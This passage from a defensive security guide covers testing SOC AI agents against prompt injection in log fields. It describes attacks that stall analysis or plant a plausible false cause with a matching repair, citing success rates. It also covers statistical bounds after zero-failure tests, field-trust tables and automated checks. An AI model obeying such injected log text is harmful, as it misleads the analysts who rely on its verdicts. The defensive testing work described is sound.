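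Seymour's abstract also lists denial of analysis, in which injected text prevents an agent from reaching any conclusion. An agent that stopped halfway could pass the second and third measures, so the test should also check that the agent reaches a verdict.

A test's result can depend on the attack text. Pasquini and colleagues tried ten stock injection phrases from public sources, three times each, on the setup that had been easiest to attack, and none worked. But text that gave a false but plausible cause for the fault, with a matching repair, succeeded in 90% of 180 trials across all their setups. A team that tests only stock phrases could wrongly conclude that its agent is safe.

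The test should also use the model that the SOC runs, because Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst was a poor guide to a real one.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose injected text never changes the agent's verdict in 20 trials. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

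(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | About 1,400 |
| 160 | 1.9% | About 190 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 30 |

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answers. At the highest plausible failure rate, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the team did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring that rate down to one in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

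Shah's limit for Claude Sonnet 4.6, also after 160 trials, is slightly higher at 2.3% because Shah uses a two-sided interval. That interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the table's limit allows the whole 5% at the upper end.

Both calculations assume independent trials, which is doubtful when a test repeats the same text. Shah used each of the 32 LogJack texts five times. GPT-4o resisted one of them in all five trials and obeyed another in all five. If repetitions always gave the same result, 160 trials would provide no more information than 32, and the limit would rise from 1.9% to 8.9%. A team with time for 160 trials learns more from 160 different texts than from 32 texts used five times each.

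Even then, the limit applies only to attacks like those tested. Stock phrases never worked for Pasquini and colleagues, but that result sets no upper limit on the success of their tailored text.

Marker tests need less repetition because a parser normally treats the same input the same way every time. A single marker in the wrong field shows that the table is wrong. If no marker arrives, trying another route or set of characters is more useful than sending the same marker again.

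### What makes a table out of date

A correct table can become wrong without anybody editing it.

| Change | What can go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Parser or server update | A value moves to another field or loses its escaping | Every field from that source |
| New log source | A stranger's text enters a shared field | Every shared field the source fills |
| New schema version | A field appears, changes its meaning or accepts longer text | New and changed fields |
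| New enrichment | A lookup fetches text from an attacker's server | The added fields and anything that copies them |
| New access for outsiders | A website lets strangers choose account names | Fields that contain those names |
| New model | The model responds differently to the same text | The three measures |
| New tool for a model | Text that could only distort a summary can now cause an action | The three measures and the model exposure settings |

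Many of these changes, such as the Apache update that changed the last entry of X-Forwarded-For, cause no error message. A marker in that header would have revealed the change.

When a model gains a tool, the tiers stay the same, but the exposure settings may no longer be safe. SC Media reports that in Tenet's Cloudflare demonstration, the Cursor agent had read permissions through one connection and write permissions through another. Someone who reviewed each connection separately could have approved both without noticing that the agent could both read a stranger's text and change the site's settings. The review should therefore cover everything the agent can do, including with tools it already had.

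### Version control, automatic checks and an owner

The table should be a text file under version control, which keeps every earlier version and records who changed what and why. This is how the corrected hostname entry might look:

```
field: host.name
source: guest-network address server
assumed_attacker: visitor with a laptop
tier: attacker-written
max_characters: 100
used_by: [new-device alert title, incident summary]
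parser_version: 3.2
last_tested: 2026-09-14
owner: log engineering
```

Each time somebody proposes a change to the table, a parser, a detection rule or a prompt, software can check that:

- every field in the schema has an entry, with missing ones counted as attacker-written
- no derived field has a higher tier than its inputs allow, unless the entry explains the exception
- no rule closes alerts or starts actions using a field below the required tier
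- no prompt includes more of a field than its exposure level permits
- the parser version in the entry matches the one in use

A failed check should block the change until somebody fixes the problem. These checks compare files with each other, so they can't detect when a vendor changes a cloud log without notice. To catch those changes, the team also needs to run the marker test on a schedule, perhaps nightly for sources that outsiders can reach directly.

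Randi and Sutedjo, whose Google poster is in AI Village's archive, recommend the same approach for injection tests because manual testing can't provide continuous coverage. Marker tests are easier to automate, since a program only has to search for a string. The program should distinguish between a marker that didn't arrive and one it couldn't send or search for, so that a broken test isn't mistaken for a clean result.

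Scheduled tests will set off alerts. Sending test records to a separate dataset, based on the credentials of the test system that delivered them, is safer than ignoring any record that contains a marker. An attacker who learned the marker could use it to hide.

The table needs an owner who can reject changes, because an engineer whose rule fails the checks can make it pass by raising the tier of one field. The owner should approve a higher tier only with a new test result and a review by someone other than the engineer who requested it. Anyone should be able to lower a tier immediately, because the field would stay trusted during a review.

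Lowering a field's tier also means that past decisions based on that field may have been wrong. In the hostname example, the version history shows when the field entered the middle tier, and the parser's history may show when visitors' device names began to appear in it. The team can then search that period for alerts that software closed or machines that it isolated because of a hostname, and have an analyst reopen those cases.
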